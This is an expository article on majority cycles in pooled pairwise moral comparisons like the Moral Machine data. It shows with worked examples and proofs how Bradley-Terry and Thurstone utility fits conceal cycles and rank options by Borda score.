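# Majority cycles in pooled moral comparisons, and what a fitted utility scale hides about the raters

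## Moral comparisons, majority cycles and utility scales

A moral comparison asks which of two outcomes is better, or less bad. Researchers who want to know how the public would settle matters of life and death put many such questions to many people, pool the answers, and use them to compute a single scale that gives every outcome a number. The pooled answers do not always fit such a scale, because the majorities can form a cycle in which a first outcome beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. This can happen even when nobody contradicted themselves. The usual statistical methods still produce a scale, and readers cannot tell from its numbers that there was a cycle.

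A *rater* is a person who answers moral comparisons. In a *pairwise comparison*, a rater sees two *options* and says which they prefer. An option is an outcome, such as sparing a particular group of people in a road accident. *Pooled data* are all the raters' answers combined, without regard to who gave which.

### Why researchers ask in pairs and pool the answers

Much of the recent work began with machines that may have to choose between people. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, argue that the main obstacle to automating such choices is that there is no formal statement of the correct ethical principles, which philosophers have disputed for centuries. They propose using people's opinions instead. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, give a more practical reason for asking the public: even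 if ethicists agreed on how a self-driving car should behave in an unavoidable crash, their agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and avoided the cars. Awad and colleagues built the Moral Machine, a website where visitors choose which of two groups such a car should spare, and collected 39.61 million decisions.

Each question asks raters to compare only two outcomes because pairs are easy to judge. Few people could rank thirty accident outcomes, and fewer still could give each one a meaningful number, but most can say which of two they find worse. However, their answers don't show how strong their preferences are. A rater who finds one option slightly better gives the same answer as a rater who finds it overwhelmingly better.

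Pooling is partly necessary because no rater will judge more than a small fraction of the possible scenarios. Outcomes differ in many respects at once, and Awad and colleagues point out that combining a dozen moral preferences leads to millions of scenarios. The portion of the Moral Machine data that Noothigattu and colleagues used contains 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people, or about 14 each, far too few to show how any one person would rank every outcome.

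Noothigattu and colleagues quote a position paper by Conitzer and colleagues, which suggests that an aggregate of many people's moral views may be better than any one person's because individual mistakes cancel out. This is plausible if the raters are all aiming at the same answer and missing it in different directions. The argument is much weaker when they disagree because they value different things, which can produce circular majorities without anyone making a mistake.

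### Majorities, rankings and cycles

For each pair of options, the *majority relation* gives the one that more than half of the raters prefer. If the raters split evenly, the pair has no majority.

Preferences are *transitive* when preferring A to B and B to C implies preferring A to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work shaped modern social choice theory (the study of how individual preferences combine into collective ones), counted transitivity as part of rational preference. Here, a consistent rater is one whose preferences are transitive.

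Three options make three pairs, so a rater who must choose one option from each pair can give eight possible sets of answers. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) list all eight in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*. Six correspond to the six ways of ranking three options, and the other two are cycles, one in each direction. A consistent rater always gives one of the six rankings, but the majority relation among consistent raters can still be a cycle, a set of answers that none of them gave.

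The discovery is due to the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician who published it in 1785 in a long essay on probability and voting. He wanted a better way to run elections, and objected that the ordinary method records only each voter's favourite, not their preferences among the other candidates. One of his examples, which Barnett translates in *The French Connection*, has 60 voters, of whom 23 put A first, 19 put B first and 18 put C first. A wins the ordinary election. But A's supporters all prefer C to B, B's supporters all prefer C to A, and 16 of C's 18 supporters prefer B to A. In pairwise votes, C therefore beats A by 37 to 23 and B by 41 to 19, despite having the fewest first places.

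An option that beats every other option by majority is a *Condorcet winner*. Even with only three voters, there may be none. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, the first voter ranks the options A, B, C, the second ranks them B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. This circular majority preference is called a *Condorcet cycle*. Each voter has a clear favourite, but whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another.

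Condorcet did not think this ruled out voting by pairs. According to another instalment of the same Mathematical Association of America (MAA) history, he called such results "contradictory systems" and spent several pages of the essay on how to find the winner most likely to be correct.

### An example with 100 raters

The same pattern arises easily in moral comparisons. Suppose that three options differ in how many lives they save, how young the people spared are, and how far those people were obeying the law. All three attributes are among the nine that Awad and colleagues varied. Give each option a level from 0 to 2 on each attribute, with 0 the lowest of the three, and write the levels in the order (lives saved, youth, lawfulness):

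- A = (2, 1, 0)
- B = (1, 0, 2)
- C = (0, 2, 1)

Option A might spare a large group of middle-aged people crossing against the signal, option B a smaller group of elderly people crossing legally, and option C a single child at a crossing where the signal has failed.

Now suppose that, of 100 raters, 40 care only about lives, 30 only about lawfulness and 30 only about youth.

| Raters | Care only about | Order | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
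|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | lives saved | A, B, C | A | B | A |
| 30 | lawfulness | B, C, A | B | B | C |
| 30 | youth | C, A, B | A | C | C |
| **Majority** | | | **A, 70 to 30** | **B, 70 to 30** | **C, 60 to 40** |

A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The margins are too wide for a few careless answers to have changed the results, and every rater in the table is consistent. The cycle arises because a different majority decides each comparison. Those who count lives and those who favour the young agree that A is better than B, but disagree on the other two pairs. Those who count lives and those who respect the law both put B above C. Only those who count lives put A above C, and the other 60 raters outvote them.

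No option here is a Condorcet winner, so the result of successive votes depends on which pair the raters vote on first. If they start with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If they start with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If they start with C and A, C wins and then loses to B. Any of the three options can therefore be the final choice, even though the same 100 people vote the same way each time.

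A *utility function* gives each option a number, with higher numbers for better options. Every rater in the example has one. For those who care about lives it can simply be the first level in the list, which is 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The majority relation has none. Call the numbers $u_A$, $u_B$ and $u_C$. To agree with the first majority, $u_A$ must be greater than $u_B$; to agree with the second, $u_B$ must be greater than $u_C$; to agree with the third, $u_C$ must be greater than $u_A$. Together these give

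$$u_A > u_B > u_C > u_A,$$

which would make $u_A$ greater than itself. Equal numbers do not help, since each majority calls for a strict difference. Nor does a more elaborate formula with more attributes in it, because the argument makes no use of where the numbers come from. The best that any scale can do is agree with two of the three majorities and contradict the third, as the orders A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B all do. The three remaining orders contradict two.

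A majority cycle among some options doesn't rule out an overall winner. If we add a fourth option, D = (3, 3, 3), which is better than the others on every attribute, all 100 raters prefer it to A, B and C. D is then a Condorcet winner, even though the other three still form a cycle. Livson and Prokopenko make the general point that a cycle among three options still allows another option to rank above all three, but a cycle through every option leaves no overall ranking.

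### Random utility models

Researchers who compute a scale from pairwise comparisons do not usually require it to agree with every majority. They look for utilities that make the answers probable. For this they need a model that turns utilities into probabilities, and the common choice is a *random utility model*. In such a model each option has one utility plus random noise, drawn afresh for every answer, and the rater chooses the option with the higher draw. The probability of choosing A over B is therefore

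$$P(A \text{ over } B) = P(u_A + \varepsilon_A > u_B + \varepsilon_B),$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ and $\varepsilon_B$ are the two pieces of noise. The models differ in the shape of the noise.

The *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952, uses the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_A - u_B)}}.$$

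The *Thurstone–Mosteller model* has normally distributed noise in place of the logistic function:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \Phi(u_A - u_B),$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. Noothigattu and colleagues give the noise on each option a variance of ½, so that the difference between two options has a variance of 1 and the formula needs no extra constant. They also describe the Plackett–Luce model, which covers rankings of any length and takes its noise from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided relative of the bell curve. The difference between two independent Gumbel draws of the same scale follows the logistic curve, so for a single pair, with the scale set to 1, Plackett–Luce is Bradley–Terry.

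Both formulas give a 50 per cent probability of choosing A when the utilities are equal. When A is one unit above B, the probability is 73 per cent under Bradley–Terry and 84 per cent under Thurstone–Mosteller, so the units of the two scales are not interchangeable. In both models, the probability of choosing A exceeds one half exactly when $u_A$ is greater than $u_B$. The majorities that either model predicts therefore follow the order of the utilities and can never form a cycle.

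The noise term has to cover everything that makes two answers to the same question differ. Answers can differ because a rater is unsure and might answer differently tomorrow, or because two raters hold settled but opposite views. Pooled data do not separate these cases, and neither formula distinguishes them. In the example, all 100 raters have settled views.

*Maximum likelihood* is the standard way to estimate utilities from answers. The researcher starts with trial utilities, uses the formula to work out how probable each recorded answer would be, and multiplies these probabilities to get the probability of the whole data set. A computer then adjusts the utilities until no further change makes the product larger. The resulting values are the *fitted utilities*. Only the differences between them are meaningful, because adding ten to every utility leaves every probability unchanged. Researchers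 therefore usually set one option's utility, or the average, to zero.

For a single pair, if 70 of 100 raters choose A over B, the answers are most probable when the model's probability for A is 70 per cent, which under Bradley–Terry means a gap of about 0.85. With three options, the model has three vote shares to match but only two gaps to adjust, because the distance from A to C is the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C. A Bradley–Terry scale that reproduced a 70 per cent majority for A over B and another for B over C would have to put A about 1.69 above C. It would then predict that 84 per cent of raters prefer A to C, whereas 40 per cent of the 100 raters in the example do.

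Given such a mismatch, maximum likelihood gives up some accuracy on each pair to make the data as a whole as probable as the model allows. It does not first check whether the majorities form a ranking. Under Bradley–Terry, as long as every option has won at least some answers against each of the others, exactly one set of gaps fits best, and the computation will find it even if the majorities form a cycle.

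## Mathematical results: when consistent raters produce a cycle and when they cannot

### How large the majorities in a cycle can be

Take the three statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A". A rater who ranks the three options agrees with at least one of these statements and at most two, since agreeing with all three or with none would be a cycle. Write $p_{AB}$ for the share of raters who prefer A to B, and likewise for the other pairs. Because every consistent rater contributes one or two agreements,

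$$1 \le p_{AB} + p_{BC} + p_{CA} \le 2.$$

A majority cycle in this direction requires all three shares to be above one half, so their sum must be above 1.5. Consistent raters can produce such a cycle because their shares can sum to as much as 2. The three shares cannot all be above two thirds, because their sum would then be above 2.

In the example with 100 raters, the shares are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6, which add up to the limit of 2. This happens because every rater holds the ranking ABC, BCA or CAB, and each of these agrees with two of the three statements. A rater with one of the three reverse rankings would lower the sum, because those agree with only one statement.

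A sum above 1.5 does not guarantee a cycle. List (2001), in *Some Remarks on the Probability of Cycles*, gives an exact test, which he credits to Nicholas Miller. The test first removes pairs of raters with exactly opposite rankings, since they offset each other in every contest. There is a cycle if the remaining raters hold all three of the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or all three reverses, and each ranking accounts for less than half of those remaining. In the example, no raters are removed, and the largest group has 40 of the 100 raters. If the raters who care only about lives grew to more than half, their ranking would win every contest and the cycle would disappear.

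If the sum is above 2 and everyone answered all three questions, some raters must have answered in a circle, and their share is at least the excess over 2. Let $c$ be the share who agree with all three statements. The others agree with at most two, so the sum is at most $2(1-c) + 3c = 2 + c$. For example, majorities of 80, 75 and 70 per cent add up to 2.25, so at least a quarter of the raters answered in a circle.

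A sum between 1 and 2 does not show that the raters were consistent. Three majorities of 60 per cent add up to 1.8, and a suitable mixture of rankings would produce them. However, 60 raters who answer in a circle one way and 40 who do so the other way would produce the same majorities.

The inequality also assumes that the same raters judge all three pairs. If only the raters who care about lives compare A with B, only those who care about lawfulness compare B with C, and only those who care about youth compare C with A, then all three votes are unanimous and the sum is 3, although every rater is consistent. Assigning pairs to raters at random removes this bias but leaves sampling error. If a separate random sample of 100 raters from a large population with the same 40:30:30 split judged each pair, the sum would exceed 2 about half the time.

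Longer cycles allow larger majorities. With $n$ options in a circle, a ranking can agree with at most $n-1$ of the $n$ statements that each option beats the next, so every majority can be as large as $(n-1)/n$. For example, if ten equal groups rank ten options in the same circular order, each starting from a different option, the result is a cycle in which every majority is 90 per cent.

### Raters who weigh features

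These limits apply to any consistent raters. To find out which kinds of disagreement lead to a cycle, we need some account of why raters prefer what they do. A common one gives each rater *feature weights*, numbers that say how much they care about each attribute. If $w$ is the list of a rater's weights and $x$ and $y$ are the attribute levels of two options, the rater prefers $x$ to $y$ when

$$w \cdot (x - y) > 0,$$

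where the dot means multiplying attribute by attribute and adding up. Call this number the rater's score for the pair. A majority prefers $x$ to $y$ when more than half of the scores are positive, which is the same as saying that the median score is positive.

Pivato (2014), in *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, states this median condition for utilities of any kind and compares it with the utilitarian one. A utilitarian who wants the largest total looks at the mean score instead. If the median and the mean have the same sign on every pair, Pivato shows, there is a Condorcet winner and it also has the highest total utility. In the example they do not:

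| Comparison | 40 raters: lives | 30 raters: lawfulness | 30 raters: youth | Median score | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +1 | −2 | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| B over C | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | +0.1 |
| C over A | −2 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.2 |

The mean differences from A to B, B to C and C back to A sum to zero, so they can't all be positive, but the medians can. In each of these comparisons, a majority slightly prefers one option and a minority prefers the other twice as strongly, but a vote counts only how many raters prefer each option.

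The mean scores assume that one unit means the same for every rater, which cannot be tested with pairwise answers. Multiplying the weights of the 30 raters who care about youth by ten changes none of their answers, but it changes the order by mean weights from A, B, C to C, A, B. The same problem affects any method that averages raters' weights, including the voting system of Noothigattu and colleagues.

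### Why symmetrical disagreement cannot cycle

Suppose the weights are spread symmetrically around their mean $m$. For every rater with weights $w$ there is then a mirror-image rater with weights $2m - w$. Put the two together and add their scores for $x$ over $y$:

$$w \cdot (x-y) + (2m - w)\cdot(x-y) = 2m \cdot (x-y).$$

If $m \cdot (x-y)$ is positive, at least one rater in each pair has a positive score and prefers $x$. At least half of the population therefore prefers $x$, and $y$ cannot have a majority. If $m \cdot (x-y)$ is zero, the two scores in each pair cancel and the vote is tied. So a majority can prefer $x$ to $y$ only if $m \cdot x$ is greater than $m \cdot y$. Since $m \cdot x$ is a utility scale and every majority agrees with it, the majorities cannot form a cycle. The majority relation is the ranking by mean weights, except that options with different mean scores may tie.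 Such ties cannot arise if some raters have weights close to $m$.

The raters may still disagree a great deal. Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Context-Dependent Agent Evaluation with Orthogonal Equilibrium Learning* that models with a single score fail to reflect collective preferences when human judgements are heterogeneous. The proof shows that heterogeneity can cause a cycle only if the disagreement is also lopsided.

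The three single-issue groups are lopsided in this way. Their mean weights on lives, youth and lawfulness are (0.4, 0.3, 0.3). The mirror image of a rater who cares only about lives, (1, 0, 0), has weights (−0.2, 0.6, 0.6), and so values youth and lawfulness equally and would slightly prefer that fewer people survived. No rater in the example has such preferences, and few people do. Adding the mirror image of each of the 100 raters would tie all three contests at 100 to 100. One more rater with the mean weights would then break the ties, giving the order A, B, C.

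Exact symmetry seems unlikely in moral data. Hardly anyone gives a negative weight to saving lives, while some people give it an enormous one, so the distribution of weights probably has a long tail on one side. But symmetry is sufficient for avoiding cycles, not necessary. Pivato points out that the median is always within one standard deviation of the mean. If the mean score for a pair is larger in absolute value than the standard deviation of the scores, the majority must therefore favour the same option as the mean, however lopsided the distribution. The majority can disagree with the mean only in closer contests, such as the one between C and A in the example, where the mean score for C over A is −0.2 and the standard deviation is about 1.5.

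Pivato also shows that if people's utilities are drawn independently from a multivariate normal distribution, and no two options have the same mean, the probability that the median and mean agree on every pair approaches 1 as the population grows. For seven options and ten thousand people, using illustrative constants, he puts this probability at 97.5 per cent or more. Because the normal distribution is symmetrical, this result mostly shows that a large sample will be roughly as symmetrical as the population it is drawn from.

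### Opinion along a single line

The oldest condition that rules out cycles concerns the options, not the weights. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options can be arranged in a line so that every rater has a favourite and likes the others less the further they lie from it on either side. For example, the options might differ only in how much extra risk a self-driving car imposes on its passengers to protect pedestrians. Raters may disagree completely about the right amount, but someone who wants a moderate amount presumably prefers a small amount to none. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that under this condition the median voter's favourite beats every alternative (recounted in Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991, *Aggregation and Social Choice*).

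The three-option case shows why. If B is in the middle of the line, nobody ranks it last, so anyone who prefers A to B must rank the options A, B, C. If these raters are a majority, A also beats C, so there cannot be a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The same argument with A and C exchanged rules out the opposite cycle. In the 100-rater example, those who care about lawfulness rank A last, those who care about youth rank B last, and those who care about lives rank C last, so no option can be in the middle of the line.

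Single-peakedness would require raters to share a view of what the moral disagreement is about, even if they take opposite sides. This is plausible for a question about one trade-off, but much less plausible for the Moral Machine's accidents, which vary in nine attributes. Not every rater has to be single-peaked, however. In *Partial single-peakedness*, Feld and Grofman (1986) cite simulations that Niemi published in 1969, in which a transitive group ordering became more likely as the proportion of single-peaked voters rose.

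Even when the options cannot be placed on a line, the raters sometimes can, and this can rule out a cycle. Suppose the options differ in only two attributes, say lives and lawfulness, and no rater gives either a negative weight. The raters can then be ordered by the share of their total weight that they put on lives. If one option saves more lives and another is more lawful, the raters who prefer the first are at one end of the order and those who prefer the second are at the other. The majority therefore prefers whichever option the middle rater prefers. The same rater is in the middle for every pair, so the majority ranking matches that rater's ranking and cannot cycle. With non-negative linear weights, a cycle needs at least three attributes, the number in the example.

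### A central rater

*Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978) extends this idea to more dimensions. Each rater is a point in a space, given for instance by their list of feature weights. Preferences are *intermediate* if a rater who lies between two others shares every preference on which those two agree. Linear weights have this property, because if two weight lists both give $x$ the higher score, so does any average of them. The majority relation is then transitive if there is a central point through which every flat cut splits the population in half. The majority has the same preferences as a rater at that point. When the weights are distributed symmetrically, the point is their mean.

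For moral opinion, this would mean that one rater's weights are the median on lives against youth, on lives against lawfulness, and on every combination of the attributes. No rater in the example has such weights, because any compromise is a point inside the triangle formed by the three groups, and a cut through that point can put two groups on one side and the third on the other.

The balance has to be exact if the options can vary continuously. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, prove that an outcome is a majority equilibrium only if, for every range of directions, as many voters want to move within that range as within the opposite one. Slight changes in opinion would upset this balance. A small imbalance matters less in a study that compares a few fixed outcomes, because it can reverse only the contests that were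 already close.

### The 64 per cent bound

Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff asked how large a majority must be to rule out cycles when opinion is not exactly balanced. *On 64%-Majority Rule* (1988) notes that, without any assumption about opinion, cycles remain possible under any requirement short of unanimity, as the circle of $n$ options above also shows. But if individual preferences and their distribution each satisfy one restriction, a requirement of 64 per cent removes all cycles. Their 1991 paper extends this to a *mean-voter theorem*, which gives conditions under which no alternative can beat the mean voter's favourite with 64 per cent of the vote.

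Suppose raters have linear weights, and the mean weights favour $x$ over $y$. The raters who prefer $y$ all lie on one side of a flat cut through the space of weights, and the mean lies on the other. If the distribution of weights has the right shape, the side without the mean holds at most $1 - 1/e$ of the population, or about 63.2 per cent, whatever the number of attributes. Any majority of at least 64 per cent therefore agrees with the ranking given by the mean weights, so such majorities cannot form a cycle.

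Crès and Ünver (2005), in *Ideology and existence of 50%-majority equilibria in multidimensional spatial voting models*, describe the right shape as a σ-concave distribution over a bounded region without dents or holes. A common version requires the logarithm of the density to be concave. Roughly, opinion should have one hump and thin out steadily in every direction. The hump may be lopsided, so this condition is much weaker than symmetry. The exponential distribution, for example, meets the logarithm condition even though its tail is all on one side and 63.2 per cent of its population lies below the average.

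The condition could be roughly true of moral opinion if most people held some mixture of concerns for lives, youth and lawfulness, and progressively fewer held the purer positions. It would be false if people divided into separate camps, such as those who only count lives and those who only follow rules. With three single-issue groups of equal size, every majority in the cycle is 66.7 per cent, which is more than the theorem would allow. In the 40:30:30 example, C beats A with only 60 per cent, so a 64 per cent rule breaks the cycle even though opinion does not meet the condition. However, the rule leaves C and A unranked.

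Crès and Ünver also discuss how large a majority can oppose every outcome, using a construction by Joseph Greenberg that is a larger version of the single-issue example. With $n$ issues, $n+1$ voters have their ideal outcomes at the corners of an $n$-dimensional figure, a triangle when $n$ is 2. For any outcome, there is another that $n$ of the $n+1$ voters prefer. That majority is two thirds with two issues, three quarters with three, and close to unanimous with many.

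They argue that the worst case is unlikely if a few underlying attitudes determine people's positions on many issues. When those attitudes link the issues at random, the mean voter almost surely becomes the only equilibrium under simple majority rule as the number of issues grows. They cite Poole and Rosenthal's finding that two dimensions explain more than 80 per cent of the variation in most US congressional votes. Moral raters might be similar if, say, respect for rules shaped their answers on several attributes. But members of Congress belong to parties that bundle issues together, and people answering questions about accidents generally have no such guide.

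### How often chance alone produces a cycle

All these conditions concern the pattern of opinion. Researchers have also studied how often cycles would occur if each rater independently drew a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely, an assumption social choice theorists call the *impartial culture*.

With three raters and three options, there are $6^3 = 216$ possible combinations of rankings. A cycle requires the raters to hold A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B in some order, or the three reverse rankings in some order. That makes 12 combinations, or 5.6 per cent. As the number of raters grows, the probability rises towards

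$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.088.$$

The first term is the probability of a cycle if three independent coin tosses decided the majorities, since two of the eight possible sets of majorities are cycles. The second term reflects the raters' consistency. Someone who supports A over B and B over C must oppose C over A, which makes it harder for all three statements to win together.

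More options mean more chances for a cycle, since three options contain only one set of three and ten contain 120. In simulations with 25 raters, the chance that no option beats all the others is 8.4 per cent with three options, 24.2 per cent with five and 47.5 per cent with ten. *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (Sauermann, 2022) shows that if the number of raters stays fixed, the chance of a Condorcet winner, an option that beats all the others, falls towards zero as the number of options grows. For three raters and $n$ options, with $n$ large, the chance is approximately $2.78/\sqrt{n}$, which is about 28 per cent with a hundred options and 3 per cent with ten thousand.

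These figures do not apply to the millions of scenarios in a moral study, because under an impartial culture raters are as likely to prefer killing five people to killing one as the reverse. Sauermann makes a similar objection using the example of friends choosing a holiday rental. Some rentals are better than others, and someone who likes one beach house will probably like the next, so the rankings are neither equally likely nor unrelated.

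Even a small departure from equal likelihood changes the result. Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003), in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*, prove that with three options, the chance of a cycle goes to zero as the sample grows, unless the population is evenly split on every pair or is itself cyclic. If it is cyclic, the sample reproduces the cycle with near certainty. List finds the same two outcomes for any departure, however slight, and thinks the chance is more likely to go to zero, partly because observed cycles are rare. The figure of 8.8 per cent therefore applies almost only to a perfectly balanced population.

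Tsetlin and colleagues conclude that the impartial culture is the worst case among populations that are not already cyclic. Sauermann shows that a cyclic population can be much worse. If three raters each choose at random among only the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, they produce a cycle 22 per cent of the time, four times as often as under the impartial culture. With many raters, a cycle is almost certain. The 40:30:30 population is of this type, so collecting more answers from it would only confirm the cycle.

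Small samples can show cycles that the population does not have. Tsetlin and colleagues construct populations in which one pair is almost tied. Suppose 51 per cent of people rank the options A, B, C, while 24.5 per cent rank them B, C, A and 24.5 per cent rank them C, A, B. The population's majorities form the ranking A, B, C, but A beats C by only 51 to 49. In a random sample of 101 people, C will beat A about 42 per cent of the time. When that happens, the sample will almost always show a cycle, because the population's other two majorities are above 75 per cent. With 10,001 people, the chance that C beats A falls to about 2 per cent. Researchers therefore need to check whether a cycle's narrowest majority is large enough to rule out chance before they treat the cycle as a fact about moral opinion.

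## Mathematical results: what a Bradley–Terry fit returns when majorities cycle

You can still fit a Bradley–Terry scale when majorities cycle. If anything, a cycle makes the fitting easier, because the method fails when raters agree too closely.

### The likelihood and its single peak

To maximise the product of the answers' probabilities, researchers usually work with its logarithm, which peaks at the same place and turns the product into a sum. If $n_{ab}$ is the number of answers that chose option $a$ over option $b$, the log-likelihood is

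$$L(u) = \sum_{a \neq b} n_{ab} \log \sigma(u_a - u_b), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The second derivative of $\log \sigma(x)$ is $-\sigma(x)(1-\sigma(x))$, which is negative everywhere, so $\log \sigma$ is concave. $L$ is a sum of such terms, so it is also concave and cannot have two separate peaks. If the comparisons link all the options, directly or through other options, the only direction in which $L$ is constant is adding the same number to every utility.

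The likelihood may also have no peak. If all 100 raters rank the options A, B, C, then A never loses, so raising $u_A$ always makes the answers more probable and no finite value is best. *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons* (Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia, 2020) gives the exact condition for a finite fit. It uses a graph with an arrow from one option to another whenever at least one answer chose the first over the second. If the comparisons link all the options, a finite fit exists exactly when the graph is *strongly connected*, meaning that the arrows lead from every option to every other. The fit is then also unique, except that the same number can be added to every utility.

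A majority cycle through every option always meets this condition, because following the cycle leads from each option to all the others. The method therefore always gives an answer for such a cycle, although it can fail to give one when raters are unanimous.

Analysts can ensure that the fit always has exactly one solution by subtracting a small penalty for large utilities. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies this version.

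### Predicted wins equal observed wins

At the peak, a small change in any one utility leaves $L$ unchanged to first order. Let $N_{ab}$ be the total number of answers about $a$ and $b$. Differentiating $L$ with respect to $u_a$ and setting the result to zero gives

$$\sum_{b \neq a} n_{ab} = \sum_{b \neq a} N_{ab}\, \sigma(u_a - u_b).$$

The left side is the number of times raters chose $a$, and the right side is the expected number under the model. Without a penalty, the best-fitting scale makes the two sides equal for every option.

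The fit therefore depends only on each option's total wins and on how many questions each pair received, not on which opponents an option beat. In the example with 100 raters, A wins 70 answers against B and 40 against C, or 110 in all, while B wins 100 and C wins 90. Now take another 100 raters, of whom 55 prefer A to B, 55 prefer B to C and 55 prefer A to C. Their majorities form the ranking A, B, C, and the totals are again 110, 100 and 90. The two groups get identical fitted utilities, although only the first has a cycle.

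When every pair receives the same number of questions, the fitted utilities rank the options by total wins. If $u_A > u_B$, the model gives A a better chance than B against each of the remaining options and a better than even chance against B, so it predicts more wins for A. Predicted wins equal observed wins, so A also has more observed wins. If the two utilities are equal, so are the wins. Ranking by total wins is the same as ranking by *Borda score*, which is an option's average share of votes over all its contests.

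Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this result and show that it still holds with the penalty. They treat the rater's identity as one kind of "hidden context", something that affects the answers but is missing from the fitted data. They also checked the result by simulation, using options numbered from 0 to 1. Each option below 0.8 had a true utility equal to its number. Each option above 0.8 had a true utility of either double its number or zero, with equal probability, so its average utility was still its number. The fitted utilities followed the Borda scores closely and differed from the average utilities. For example, an option at 0.9 has a higher average utility than one at 0.79, but its Borda score is only about 0.5, compared with about 0.89 for the option at 0.79.

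### Fitting the 100 raters

With 100 answers on each pair, the condition for B is that its predicted wins add up to 100 out of 200, which puts B exactly halfway between A and C. Set $u_B$ to zero, $u_A$ to $x$ and $u_C$ to $-x$. The condition for A is then

$$\sigma(x) + \sigma(2x) = 1.1,$$

and its solution is $x \approx 0.134$. The fitted utilities are about 0.13 for A, 0 for B and −0.13 for C.

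| Comparison | Raters who agree | Model's prediction | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70 | 53.3 | +16.7 |
| B over C | 70 | 53.3 | +16.7 |
| C over A | 60 | 43.3 | +16.7 |

For the third pair, the model predicts that 57 per cent of raters prefer A to C, when only 40 per cent do. For the other two pairs, it predicts the right winner but a near tie, when the actual majority is clear. The three errors are the same size because each option's errors must cancel. If the model underestimates A's support against B, it must overestimate A's support against C by the same amount. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normally distributed noise, gives utilities of about 0.08, 0 and −0.08 and almost the same predicted percentages.

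In this case the fit contradicts only the narrowest majority, which is the least conflict possible for any scale, but a fit can do worse. Suppose that 40 raters rank the options A, B, C, another 40 rank them B, C, A, 15 rank them C, A, B and 5 rank them B, A, C. A beats B by 55 to 45, B beats C by 85 to 15, and C beats A by 55 to 45, which is another cycle. B has 130 wins, A has 100 and C has 70, so the fitted order is B, A, C, which contradicts two of the three majorities. B comes first because of its large margin over C, and the two close contests have little effect on the order.

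If the cycle is symmetrical, the fit gives every option the same utility. Three equal groups with the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB produce three majorities of two thirds. Each option is chosen in half of the answers that involve it, so equal utilities satisfy all the conditions, and the model predicts a tie on every pair. The circle of ten options in the previous section, where each option beats the next by 90 per cent to 10, also gives ten equal utilities. A reader of such a scale would naturally conclude that the public finds the options equally good, or that the raters answered at random. The likelihood would not reveal the mistake, because equal utilities give every answer a probability of one half.

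### When one question comes up more often than the others

The Borda result requires equal numbers of questions on each pair. Suppose the researchers ask about A and C ten times as often as about each of the other pairs, and the population is still split 40:30:30. They now have 1,000 answers on that pair, 400 favouring A and 600 favouring C, and 100 answers on each of the others. The totals are 470 wins for A, 100 for B and 630 for C. The fitted utilities become about −0.15 for A, 0 for B and 0.15 for C, which reverses the order from A, B, C to C, B, A even though no rater's preferences have changed.

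The new scale matches the 60 per cent majority who prefer C to A but contradicts both 70 per cent majorities. It predicts that 46 per cent prefer A to B and 46 per cent prefer B to C. The ranking reverses when there are more than twice as many questions about A and C as about each of the other pairs. At exactly twice as many, each option wins half of its answers, and all three utilities are equal.

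Noothigattu and colleagues give a more extreme set of counts, though they use them to make a different point. A beats B in 100 answers, B beats C in one, and C beats A in one. Every pair is unanimous, and the three results form a cycle. The Bradley–Terry utilities are about 2.3 for A, 0 for C and −2.3 for B, so the model gives each of the two single answers a probability of about 9 per cent. Such low probabilities may well be sensible with so few answers on those pairs, but the utilities would be the same if the counts were 100,000, 1,000 and 1,000.

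None of this would happen if the vote shares obeyed the Bradley–Terry formula. The correct utilities would then predict the observed wins however many questions were asked about each pair, and the number of questions would affect only the precision of the estimates. A researcher can therefore test a fitted scale by weighting the answers so that every pair counts equally and fitting again. If the order changes by more than sampling error would explain, the scale depends partly on how often the questionnaire asked about each pair. This can happen without anyone intending it, for example when a program generates some kinds of scenario more often than others.

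### Measuring what the scale leaves out

The standard way to find out whether a model describes the data is a *goodness-of-fit test*, which compares the observed counts with the predicted ones. One common measure is

$$G^2 = 2\sum_{a \neq b} n_{ab} \log \frac{n_{ab}}{N_{ab}\,\sigma(u_a-u_b)}.$$

$G^2$ is zero if every prediction is exact and grows as the predictions get worse. With $n$ options, there are $n(n-1)/2$ vote shares to match but only $n-1$ utility gaps to adjust, which leaves $(n-1)(n-2)/2$ shares to test the model. With three options, one share is left, and $G^2$ would exceed 3.84 only 5 per cent of the time if the model were true. $G^2$ is about 34 for the 100 raters with the cycle and about 0.3 for the other 100, who have the same fitted utilities but no cycle.

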